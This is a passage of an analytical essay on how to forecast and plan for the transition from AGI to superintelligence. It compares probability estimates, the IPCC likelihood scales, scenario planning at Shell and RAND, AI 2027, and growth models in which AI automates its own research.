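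Forecasters of the transition from AGI to superintelligence have almost no past cases to rely on. They could look at how long chess and Go programs took to get from ordinary human play to beating the best players, but those programs didn't have to outperform an organization or speed up their own development. Growth models of the transition exist, but nobody has data from above human level to test them against. These problems give readers good reason to treat any number for the length of the transition as weakly supported and to ask how the forecaster arrived at it, but they give the forecaster much less reason to keep the number private.

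### Alexander's defense of one-off probabilities

Earlier in 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander had defended giving probabilities for events that can't be repeated, in the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they largely agree with it. Alexander first argues that percentages distinguish degrees of likelihood more easily than words do. A team of experts might report that people are "very unlikely" to reach Pluto by 2050 and also "very unlikely" to reach the Andromeda galaxy, though the second is far harder to imagine. The team could invent more phrases to mark the difference, or it could use percentages, which work like a hundred phrases whose order everyone already knows.

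Alexander argues that a percentage doesn't indicate how much the forecaster knows, so he rejects the complaint that it overstates their knowledge. The probability of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin you know is biased when you don't know which way. Similarly, a person can answer "no" to a question after reading dozens of studies or after a moment's thought, and listeners who care about the difference can ask what the answer is based on.

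Alexander's other main example is Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a very good record. If they put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%, an oil trader will do better over the years using their numbers than random ones. For every useful purpose, the 17% works as the chance of impeachment, and Alexander sees no point in refusing to call it that.

Alexander concedes that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about a Mars landing, but he still thinks a probability is the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He argues that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that anyone who finds that absurd must know something relevant.

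This last step is weaker than it looks, because complete ignorance doesn't determine a probability. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the transition divides the possibilities into "ASI within five years of AGI" and "anything else". By Alexander's rule, each gets 50%. If they instead divide them into "within five years", "after five years" and "never", treating the options equally seems to require giving each a third, so the probability of a fast transition falls from 50% to 33% without any new evidence. Alexander's broader point still holds, since nobody who studies AI is completely ignorant, but two people with the same evidence can start from different probabilities and have no obvious way to resolve the disagreement.

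Alexander establishes that a probability for a one-off event is meaningful and usually clearer than a phrase. The Samotsvety example shows that such numbers can be worth money, but the trader trusts the 17% because the group has answered many similar questions. Nobody has such a record on what happens after AGI, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor complain about. The two essays conflict less than their titles suggest, because Alexander mainly discusses what a forecaster may say, while Narayanan and Kapoor mainly discuss what a government may do because of a forecast. Neither essay gives any reason to think that a particular forecast of the transition is accurate.

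### Knight on risk and uncertainty

People who think some events can't be given probabilities often appeal to the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. He wanted to explain why businesses make profits. A firm that knows the odds of a fire can treat fires as a regular cost, so competition leaves no profit in bearing that risk. Profit comes from decisions where nobody can work out the odds.

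Later in the book, Knight divides probabilities into three kinds. Some follow from general principles, like the one-in-six chance of rolling a six. Others come from counting cases, as when an insurer counts fires in similar buildings. He calls the third kind estimates, which people make when they have no valid way to group the case with others. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. He thinks the decision is so unlike any other that it is meaningless to calculate the chance of a mistake or work it out from past cases. Forecasts of the transition are plainly estimates too.

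A reader can accept everything Knight says about uncertainty and still ask a forecaster for a probability. Knight wrote that people do make probability judgments in cases like the manufacturer's, and that this "can hardly be overemphasized". He also thought that counting cases and estimating differ in degree, and that there is probably always some basis for comparison, however poor.

Knight's manufacturer judges how the expansion will turn out and how far to trust that opinion, and the decision depends on both. Alexander would leave listeners to ask about the second. Most readers of a forecast never get to question its author, so it seems better to publish both judgments.

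### Ranges of probabilities

One way to do this is to give a range. Philosophers say a person has an imprecise credence when their evidence rules out some probabilities but doesn't single one out. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect most forecasters are in this position. They note that scoring rules treat a forecaster's true belief as a single value, when it tends to be a wide range.

Betting can also give probability ranges a meaning. Consider a bet that pays $1 if ASI arrives within a year of AGI. A forecaster who gives this a probability of 10–40% would buy the bet for 10 cents or less, sell it for 40 cents or more, and decline to trade at prices in between. With a single credence of 25%, the forecaster would have to buy at 24 cents and sell at 26, which is an odd requirement when there is so little evidence.

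The standard objection is that ranges can widen until they are useless. A range of 0–100% can't be wrong, but it contains no information. A forecaster who holds it also can't learn in the normal way. Suppose researchers find evidence that is twice as likely if the transition will be short as if it will be long. By the usual rule for updating, a credence of 10% in a short transition should rise to about 18% and a credence of 40% to about 57%, so a range of 10–40% becomes 18–57%. A range of 0–100% stays the same, however much evidence of this kind comes in.

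Defenders of ranges reply that the width needs as much justification as a single number would. A forecaster who says 10–40% should be able to explain why 5% is too low (for example, AI already does a good deal of AI research) and why 60% is too high (experiments take time, and new chips take longer). A forecaster who can't justify either end should admit to having nothing to say. A fairly wide range can still be useful, because some precautions take so little money or effort that they are worth taking at 10% as well as at 40%. This reply addresses lazy ranges, but it doesn't help a planner whose best choice would be different at 10% and at 40%. That planner does at least learn that the choice depends on something nobody knows.

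### Likelihood and confidence on separate scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its authors report likelihood and confidence separately. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "likely" as a probability of 66–100%, "very likely" as 90–100% and "about as likely as not" as 33–66%. Authors rate confidence from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Readers are not supposed to turn that rating into a probability.

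Under the guidance, authors should not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. Alexander would accept 50% from someone with no information, but a climate author in that position should leave out the probability and describe the evidence as limited and the agreement as low. Authors should generally give a likelihood only when they have high confidence in it. When they understand a process poorly or can't measure it, they should explain what governs it and which indicators to watch.

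Under these rules, an IPCC for AI would probably have to do much as Genewein and colleagues did. It would report limited evidence and low agreement about the length of the transition, list the pathways and obstacles, and give no probability. That is a respectable precedent for withholding one, but Mastrandrea and colleagues were writing for large teams that have to agree on a text for governments. They also want authors to say as much as the evidence allows, avoid findings too general to be meaningful, and give numbers for the extremes of a distribution where possible, because unlikely outcomes can matter most.

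*Confident, likely, or both?* (2020) reports criticism that authors applied the IPCC's scales inconsistently in its fifth assessment and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear. The likelihood terms also overlap, which Wintle and colleagues think confuses readers. An outcome with a 95% chance, for example, is both "likely" and "very likely". The word "likely" starts at 66% for the IPCC and at 55% for US intelligence agencies.

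An individual forecaster can avoid most of this by stating both the probability and how well it is supported: "I put 25% on ASI within a year of AGI, based on one growth model and my own guess about how long experiments will take. A good measurement of research speed could move me to 10% or 50%." This would give Narayanan and Kapoor the explanation they ask for and Alexander a number to compare with other people's. A government could still reasonably decide that the support is too weak to justify a restrictive law.

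## Planning with scenarios, and how it differs from forecasting

A government might reasonably decide that every published probability for the transition has too little support to act on. It would still have to choose how many AI specialists to hire and whether to build a facility for testing dangerous models. Planners in this position often use scenarios. They write a few contrasting accounts of the future and work out how each plan would do in each one. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a way to handle uncertainty "without trying to predict the future".

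### From a decision to signposts

Scenario planning starts with a decision. According to a summary by the training website Mind Tools, the method in Peter Schwartz's book *The Art of the Long View* begins with the important choices that managers face and how they already think about them. Suppose the head of a government's AI testing office has to choose in 2027 between building a large secure laboratory, which would take three years, and hiring a small team at once. Planners can use that choice to work out which details of the future matter, which they couldn't do with a question as broad as "What will AI be like in 2040?"

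Next, they list the forces that could affect how the choice turns out, such as chip supply, elections, engineers' salaries and how much AI research AI systems can do. RANE's *Scenario Planning and Strategic Forecasting* (2015), a guide from a risk-analysis company, warns that new factors get hard to find after the first 70 or 80. It says some outlandish factors are welcome, but advises moving on once people start talking about green men from Mars.

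The planners then separate what is already settled from what is still uncertain. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, gives the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. The flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that, so people downstream can treat it as certain. Critical uncertainties are the forces that could go either way and would make a large difference. Suppose the testing office picks two: whether the transition takes one year or ten, and whether AI companies let outsiders test unreleased models.

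Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four futures. Planners would normally write each one up as a story with causes and dates. If AGI arrives in 2028, the test of the two plans looks like this:

| Future | Laboratory, ready in 2030 | Small team, ready in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| One-year transition, companies cooperate | Opens a year after ASI | Tests a few of the most important models |
| One-year transition, companies refuse | Opens a year after ASI | Has nothing to test |
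| Ten-year transition, companies cooperate | Tests every major model from 2030 | Falls behind as models multiply |
| Ten-year transition, companies refuse | Stands empty | Has nothing to test |

Both plans fail if the companies refuse, so the office should ask for a legal power to demand access, which wasn't one of the original options. It can reach that conclusion without estimating a probability. If the budget covers only one of the two plans, though, the choice depends heavily on how likely a one-year transition is, and the table doesn't help estimate that.

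Finally, the planners choose signposts, which are observable events that would suggest which future is coming. Two examples would be a company turning away outside testers and a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI.

### Kahn's scenarios and Shell's

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, developed scenarios at RAND and then at the Hudson Institute. *The Use of Scenarios* (Hudson Institute) explains his reasons. The piece comes from *The Year 2000*, which Kahn co-wrote, and was reprinted in *The Futurists* (Toffler, 1972). Kahn thought that writing out a sequence of events forces analysts to deal with details they would skip in an abstract discussion. Scenarios could also serve as artificial case histories where real cases were scarce. Analysts had no war between two nuclear-armed powers to study, and they have no past transition to ASI to study now.

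Critics complained that scenarios could be unrealistic enough to mislead people. Kahn replied that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device", and that critics couldn't be sure what the future would look like. He called plausibility a great virtue, but warned planners against considering only the most plausible events, because events often unfold in ways that most observers would have rejected as implausible. This is sensible advice, but it gives planners no clear rule for when a scenario is too implausible to consider.

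Pierre Wack and Edward Newland introduced scenario planning to business at the oil company Shell. Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they were usually right. They assumed that tomorrow would be much like today, so they failed at times of major change, when managers needed them most. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

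Shell's first scenarios were not much use either. Wack's team gave top management four futures for the oil market: business as usual, a tripling of the taxes that oil-producing governments charged, low economic growth, and a shift towards coal and nuclear power. Each was consistent and together they covered a wide range, but the managers couldn't draw any strategy from them. They routinely used geology to judge whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration, but the scenarios gave them no basis for such judgments.

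The team then studied the oil-producing countries one by one. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, giving it a reason to raise prices and perhaps cut production. Saudi Arabia could pump far more, but it already expected more money than it could usefully spend. Wack concluded that no country had both the oil to meet rising demand and a good reason to sell it.

In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. In the first family, oil supply was disrupted around 1975. In the second, the disruption was avoided. The team wrote the second family mainly to show managers what their existing plans required. One of its scenarios became known as the "three-miracles" scenario. It required huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to drain their reserves, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a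 30% chance of finding enough oil. If the outcomes in three regions were independent, the chance of success in all three would be 0.3³, or under 3%.

By 1973 Wack's team was certain the disruption would come and unsure only of its timing and size. They added two "phantom" scenarios in which it came five or fifteen years late. They didn't believe in either, but used them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. The Arab oil embargo began that October.

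Harvard Business Review (2013) argues that Shell-style planning was never really about predicting the future. Wack's account only partly supports this. His team forecast that oil prices would jump in the 1970s, though it got the date wrong. It also ranked one family of scenarios as more likely than the other and used a rough probability to dismiss a scenario that many managers believed in. Its success came at least as much from a good analysis of what the oil producers wanted as from considering several futures. The evidence is also a single case, described by the man who ran the planning. He estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers were acting on the 1972 scenarios in the months after seeing them.

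### Where the two methods differ

| | Forecasting | Scenario planning |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To estimate what will happen | To prepare for several things that could happen |
| Output | A date, a probability or a distribution | A few stories, and plans tested against each |
| Test of success | How close the forecasts came to the outcomes | Whether people decided better than they otherwise would have |
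| Likelihood | Stated | Usually left out, or kept rough |

It is hard to judge whether scenarios succeeded, because nobody can observe the decisions people would have made without them. Chermack and colleagues describe a team at NASA's Johnson Space Center that wrote three scenarios taking account of emerging commercial and foreign space programs. Many of the center's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they replaced the scenarios with their own, which fitted their existing assumptions. The rejected ideas still spread, and the center later formed alliances with industry and created the post of chief technologist. In 2020 SpaceX, a private company, flew NASA astronauts to orbit.

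Either side could cite this case. The scenarios described something important that the leadership had dismissed, but they didn't persuade the leadership when it mattered. If the leaders had been asked for a probability of private crewed flights by 2020, colleagues could have argued with their number at the time and scored it afterwards.

### Climate scenarios without probabilities

The longest dispute over whether to give scenarios probabilities comes from climate research. In 2000 the IPCC, whose later guidance told authors how to express likelihood, published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. It contained 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100, none of which assumed new climate policies. The report called them equally valid and gave none a probability.

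The next year the IPCC ran a selection of these scenarios through climate models and reported that the world would warm by between 1.4 and 5.8 °C by 2100. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* that the IPCC hadn't said how likely these outcomes were. A government would respond very differently to 5.8 °C if it was a remote possibility than if it was about as likely as any other figure in the range. If the experts didn't give probabilities, Schneider argued, users would assign their own, and they knew less than the experts did.

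The report highlighted six scenarios, and a reader who treats them all alike in effect gives each a probability of one in six. If two of the six have high emissions, this reader puts the chance of high emissions at 33%. If the report had highlighted two more high-emissions scenarios, the reader's estimate would have risen to 50%, although nothing about the world would have changed.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the report, defended the omission in a reply to *Nature*. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, and that nobody can take repeated measurements of how societies develop over a century. They said expert guesses would make the uncertainty look smaller than it was. They wanted researchers to study the whole range of outcomes, including those that seemed unlikely, instead of guessing which outcome was most likely.

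Their first point holds only if probabilities must come from counting cases, which followers of Ramsey and de Finetti reject. A better reason for caution is that emissions depend on people's decisions, which depend partly on the forecast. But the scenarios already assumed no new climate policy, so the experts could have given probabilities under the same condition without predicting what governments would do.

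Schneider turned out to be mostly right. In 2011 climate researchers adopted a new set of four pathways, again without probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, was near the top of the range of published scenarios that assumed no climate policy. Many researchers and journalists nevertheless called it "business as usual" and treated its results as what would happen if governments did nothing.

Writing in *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers to stop presenting RCP8.5 as the most likely outcome. The scenario assumed that the world would burn about five times as much coal by 2100, which had become very hard to believe. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that cumulative emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%, so it was still useful for studying the next few decades. In 2021 the IPCC, which had declined to give likelihoods for scenarios two decades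 earlier, described the likelihood of such high emissions as low, given recent developments in energy.

Probabilities published in 2000 might still have been inaccurate. Experts might have missed how cheap solar power would become and assigned a high probability to heavy coal use. But readers could have seen that estimate and watched the experts lower it.

Leaving likelihoods out can also make it easier for companies to choose convenient futures. Chermack and colleagues describe a study in which Wade and colleagues examined the climate scenarios published by 24 large Australian companies. The companies used widely different temperatures and data, and most gave few details about their assumptions or how the scenarios had affected their strategy. Wade and colleagues concluded that this left room for cherry-picking. An AI company could cherry-pick by testing its safety plans only against a slow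 transition.

### RAND's case for treating AGI forecasts as scenarios

In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues recommended that governments use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimizing their plans around a date. They compared this with defense planning, where planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like 9/11 without first agreeing on a probability, even if they consider it unlikely. These planners look for contingencies that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially those that nobody has prepared for properly.

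Sarma and colleagues have good reasons for this advice. Experts who look at the same data reach very different conclusions about AGI, and may keep disagreeing until it arrives or clearly fails to. Officials have also tended to neglect forecasts, partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular policy would make it more or less likely. And plans made for a difficult future often work in an easier one, but those that assume a comfortable future may be useless if it turns out to be difficult.

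They add that forecasts can change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips, but chip companies then used it as a timetable because any firm that fell behind it would lose to competitors. A widely believed forecast of a short transition could attract investment that shortens it, or alarm governments into slowing it down. A set of scenarios can include both reactions, while a single probability has to average over them.

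For the period after AGI, Sarma and colleagues describe three positions that planners could turn into scenarios:

- AI improves quickly but continuously over several years, and each advance has visible effects before the next one comes.
- Automated research compresses years of progress into months or weeks inside a company, before outsiders notice much.
- Shortages of hardware, data or ideas hold progress back, and ASI takes a decade or more even after AI can do all the research.

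A government might do well in the first of these futures by watching the economy and responding to it, but in the second it would need to know what was happening inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues propose two signposts that would help. If AI systems can finish software projects that take several weeks, or do more than half of AI research, planners should revise any plan that relies on a long wait. But Sarma and colleagues warn against making the response automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone has changed policy dramatically.

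### Can planners avoid likelihoods?

Sarma and colleagues want planners to concentrate on plausible scenarios, but it's hard to see how anyone could identify them without a rough idea of likelihood. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan and a New Zealand invasion of Australia would both be consequential, and Australia is presumably much less prepared for an invasion by New Zealand than Taiwan is for one by China. Defense planners still ignore the New Zealand scenario because they think its probability is close to zero.

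The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published an unusually detailed account of how it chose its AI scenarios, so outsiders can see where it used judgments of likelihood. Its staff started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether the United States and China are in a state-funded race. These questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The staff discarded the sets they found "inconsistent, implausible, or irrelevant" and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

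They could discard inconsistent answers by logic alone. For instance, if one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors, the best American and Chinese developers can't be equally advanced. They could also discard some answers as irrelevant without calling them unlikely. They left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers.

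Judgments of plausibility are different because they depend on likelihood. The staff ruled out a US–China race without automated AI research because they thought AI would probably not become an urgent enough security issue. That judgment affects a quarter of the possible answers (128 of 512). The centre had already used likelihoods to choose which possibilities readers would see when it considered giving likelihoods for its final scenarios. It decided not to give them because it wanted readers to take each possibility seriously.

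Its choice of questions also mattered. The staff considered asking whether a developer would go from half-automated AI research to ASI in less than a month, but left this off the list of nine because they thought it mostly affected the risk of misalignment. A planner who cares mainly about the length of the transition would probably have kept it.

An outside forecast can show whether a set of scenarios covers enough ground. The centre estimated how AI would score in each scenario on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research tasks on which the best AI scored 0.75 in 2024. Its estimate for the end of 2025 in the fastest scenario was about 1.21, which was also the median forecast on Metaculus. Forecasters there thought AI was about as likely as not to beat the centre's most extreme case for that year. A reader with only the scenarios would have taken 1.21 as the upper end of what was possible.

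Sarma and colleagues can accept all this, because they advise planners not to debate *precise* probabilities, and a planner deciding which scenarios to include needs only a rough threshold. If the threshold is 1%, someone who gives a one-year transition a 5% chance and someone who gives it a 50% chance will both include it. They will disagree again when they divide a budget between that scenario and a slower one. Planners should publish the threshold, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a missing scenario fell below 1% or merely seemed strange to the planners, as commercial spaceflight did at NASA.

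### *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*

The best-known scenario about the transition was also meant as a prediction. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called the story their best guess and said their goal was "predictive accuracy". They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would follow from the last, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The story has two endings, one in which developers race ahead and a more hopeful one in which they slow down.

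They also gave some of Kahn's reasons. They thought describing the whole course of events would make them notice questions they would otherwise miss. Like Sarma and colleagues, they compared their work to military exercises about Taiwan. They admitted the task was impossible to do well, since superhuman AI would be an even larger break with the past than a world war. But they also wanted concrete claims that people could check years later, which a planner who only wants to test a strategy doesn't need.

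The AI Futures Project's second scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), recommends a course in which the world delays ASI until 2040. Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* distinguishes extrapolative scenarios, which start from the present and extend current tendencies, from normative ones, which start from a future that people want to reach or avoid and work backward to what could lead there. *AI 2027* is mostly extrapolative and *AI 2040* is normative.

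So the change from 2027 to 2040 in the titles doesn't mean that the group now expects ASI thirteen years later. If ASI arrives in 2031 because governments ignored the advice, *AI 2040* will not have been wrong about the date. Critics could still show that its advice was bad, for example because no government could enforce the delay or because the delay would create worse dangers.

The dates in *AI 2027* caused confusion. A story has to be set at a particular time, so Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the year they thought most likely for AGI, although their median estimates were later. In November 2025 they added a note at the top to explain this, but several newspapers still confused the most likely year with the medians in early 2026.

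The mode and median differ because AGI can arrive many decades later than expected but only a few years earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and the remaining 45% to later years or never. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. If the forecaster publishes the mode one year and the median the next, a careless reader will report a two-year delay even though the probabilities haven't changed.

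In Kokotajlo's case, the forecast had changed too, and the size of the change depends on what one compares:

| Comparison | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mode with mode | 2027 | 2028 |
| Median with median | 2028 | 2030 |
| Old mode with new median | 2027 | 2030 |

The last row makes the delay look largest, but it is the only one that compares different things. Newspapers used this comparison, and so did Sarma and colleagues, who say in a footnote that Kokotajlo moved from about 2027 to about 2030. They think the difference matters little to policymakers, since both dates are much earlier than most experts expected five years before. That's reasonable for a government deciding whether to take AGI seriously at all, but the difference does matter to someone who wants to know how much the forecaster learned in a year.

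The writers set their story by the mode of their forecasts, but their medians fell after 2027. Many readers missed that the writers therefore thought AGI would more likely than not come later than in the story.

### Why a detailed story is less likely than it seems

*AI 2027* is full of detail, and Sarma and colleagues report a disagreement about whether the detail helps. Supporters of such stories argue that skeptics have to say which step they find implausible. Critics reply that a story can be implausible as a whole even if each step is plausible.

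The arithmetic supports the critics, because a story can be unlikely even when every step in it is likely. If a story has ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Even at 95% per step, the chance is only about 60%.

The steps in a real scenario are rarely independent. Suppose all ten depend on whether computing power keeps growing fast. They will tend to happen or fail to happen together, so the chance of all ten could be much higher than 11%. But it can't be higher than 80%, because the whole story can't be more likely than any one of its steps. Adding an eleventh step can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged.

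People often judge a detailed scenario to be more probable than a less detailed one, because details make a story easier to imagine. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters and planners. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations between the United States and the Soviet Union would be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, even though the two events can't both happen without a suspension. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension seem more likely.

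Critics can misuse the calculation as well. Even if the story in *AI 2027* has only an 11% chance, ASI could be much more likely, because it could arrive in other ways. If there were five mutually exclusive routes to ASI, each with an 11% chance, the chance of reaching it by one of them would be 55%. So someone who rejects the story because of its details has shown very little about when ASI will arrive.

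### A disputed survey question

Adding probabilities to scenarios can easily go wrong, as a recent dispute shows, even though it seems to solve many of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts to track how their views change. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

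A critic objected that the institute had presented the experts' answers as plain probabilities. The experts had actually been asked to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

Two experts can both answer 23% and expect very different outcomes. One might be sure that about a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid", while the other might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will. Strictly, the number is the probability that a panelist picked at random will choose "rapid", not the probability of rapid progress.

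The other problem is that even the best-matching scenario may fit poorly. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, beats any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer by itself. If AI does the first three but finds no cures, panelists might well choose "rapid" anyway, although the full scenario would not have come true. The slow scenario has the same problem. The critic thought it already described very capable AI, and panelists who saw less progress than that would still have had to choose it.

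The question has a sensible purpose, since nobody can measure "the general level of AI progress" in 2030, but the institute can ask its panel to vote and then score everyone's predictions of the vote. Connacher Murphy, the lead author of the panel's first report, agreed that the figures should not appear without the words "best matching" and promised to revise the report. An institute employee who had answered the survey admitted to misreading the question too. The employee still thought the answers were some evidence that experts take rapid progress much more seriously than the critic, who put the probability of the rapid scenario at less than 1 in 10,000. Another defender, from outside the institute, considered the mistake minor and read the slow scenario as AI doing some of the tasks in various jobs without replacing the workers.

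The employee is probably right about the large gap. Experts who thought rapid progress almost impossible would be unlikely to expect a quarter of their colleagues to choose it in 2030. But the answers can't distinguish a 10% chance of rapid progress from a 30% chance, and they are even less informative about whether AI will cure a cancer by 2030. The institute would have to ask the cancer question separately.

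## What growth models can say about the length of the transition

Forecasters can also estimate the probability of a rapid transition with a growth model, rather than by asking experts for an overall impression. A modeler writes equations for how AI improves, chooses values for the quantities in them, and calculates when AI would reach a given level. Readers can then see which assumptions lead to a short transition and change the ones they doubt.

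### Constant growth

In the simplest model, effective compute grows by the same factor every year. Genewein and colleagues put that factor at about ten, but we can suppose it is anywhere from five to twenty.

| Growth per year | Rise after ten years | Time to a millionfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | about 10^7 | 8.6 years |
| 10-fold | 10^10 | 6.0 years |
| 20-fold | about 10^13 | 4.6 years |

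The highest and lowest forecasts of effective compute ten years ahead differ by a factor of a million, but their dates for a millionfold rise are only four years apart. The dates are closer because the waiting time is the logarithm of the rise divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, and logarithms change slowly. At fivefold yearly growth, for example, a millionfold rise takes 6 ÷ 0.70, or 8.6 years. So a forecaster with little idea how much effective compute the world will have in 2036 can still give a fairly narrow range of dates for a fixed threshold.

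Nobody knows the threshold for ASI, so even if growth were known to be exactly tenfold a year, the transition could take anywhere from three years (for a thousandfold rise) to nine years (for a billionfold rise). If the growth rate is also uncertain, the range widens to between 2.3 years (a thousandfold rise at twentyfold growth) and 12.9 years (a billionfold rise at fivefold growth).

The growth rate may also change. If companies stopped increasing their spending on chips, growth would fall to 4.5-fold a year, and a millionfold rise would take 9.2 years instead of six.

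### When AI does the research

Constant growth is an odd assumption for a period in which AI takes over the research that drives the growth. Charles Jones's 1995 equation for innovation, which is standard in economics, can account for this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies the equation to AI software. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

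Let A be the level of AI technology and E the amount of research labor. The equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. The other exponent, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a team of fixed size achieves half the percentage growth once the technology has doubled.

Suppose AI now does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting that into the equation and dividing by A gives

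growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Each time A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and the harder problems divide it by 2^β. If λ is greater than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If λ is smaller, each takes longer.

In the table, β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings are about a thousandfold rise, and twenty are about a millionfold.

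| λ | Second doubling | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 70 months | 87 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 120 months | 240 months |
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 242 months | 1,210 months |

Researchers usually express the threshold as a ratio, r = λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. A modest difference in r can separate a seven-year transition from one that takes a century, yet the first sign of that difference would only be a second doubling that took ten months instead of fourteen.

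The threshold for ASI also matters far less when progress accelerates. Requiring a millionfold rise instead of a thousandfold one adds 17 months when λ is 1.2 and about 80 years when λ is 0.8.

### Why progress would not become infinite

With λ at 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that an infinite number of them would take about 93 months. Taken literally, the formula implies that AI technology becomes infinite in the eighth year, at a point mathematicians call a singularity.

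Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this would really happen. Chips can run only so fast, researchers must solve some problems in sequence, and any kind of hardware or algorithm has a best possible version. Ord adds that most models leave out another limit, the time it takes to complete one cycle of the feedback loop. An AI system has to design a successor, which must be trained before it can start work on the next one. Frontier training runs can take three months or more.

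If that cycle can never take less than a month, at most twelve can happen in a year, and twelve finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. A singularity would need the cycle time itself to shrink towards zero, as in a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, computers double in speed in two years. AI researchers running on them then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with speed becoming infinite after four years. Ord thinks real cycle times will stop falling well before they get close to zero. Progress might accelerate while AI shortens the cycle, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the cycle can't get any shorter, and then level off.

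A short transition is still possible. If ASI needs only ten doublings, AI could reach it long before the formula stops working. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### Estimates of the return to research

Chan and colleagues rely mainly on estimates of r that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from past progress in three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and all imply acceleration. The 90% intervals are 0.73–2.09, 0.38–2.71 and 1.07–3.21, so only the last lies entirely above 1.

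Averaging the central estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of AI training efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. Better software currently doubles this efficiency about every 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues calculate that after about 17 months, or nine doublings, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. But if r is 0.73, at the bottom of one of the intervals, and β stays the same, nine doublings would take about eight years, and progress would slow to less than a fifth of today's pace.

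The average for λ, 1.40, looks strange because it would mean that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress. Economists usually assume that λ can't exceed 1, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. But setting λ to 1 and keeping the same ratio of λ to β would lengthen the 17 months only to about 23. The result depends mostly on that ratio, which also has problems.

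AI companies bought far more chips during the years the estimates cover, so some of the gains that Ho and Whitfill credit to better software may have depended on more computing power. If so, r would be lower once AI had to work with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which could make the estimates of r too low. Ho and Whitfill also had to approximate research effort by counting people who had published papers. And economists have tested the equation mainly on industries that grow by a few percent a year, which is far slower than doubling every few months.

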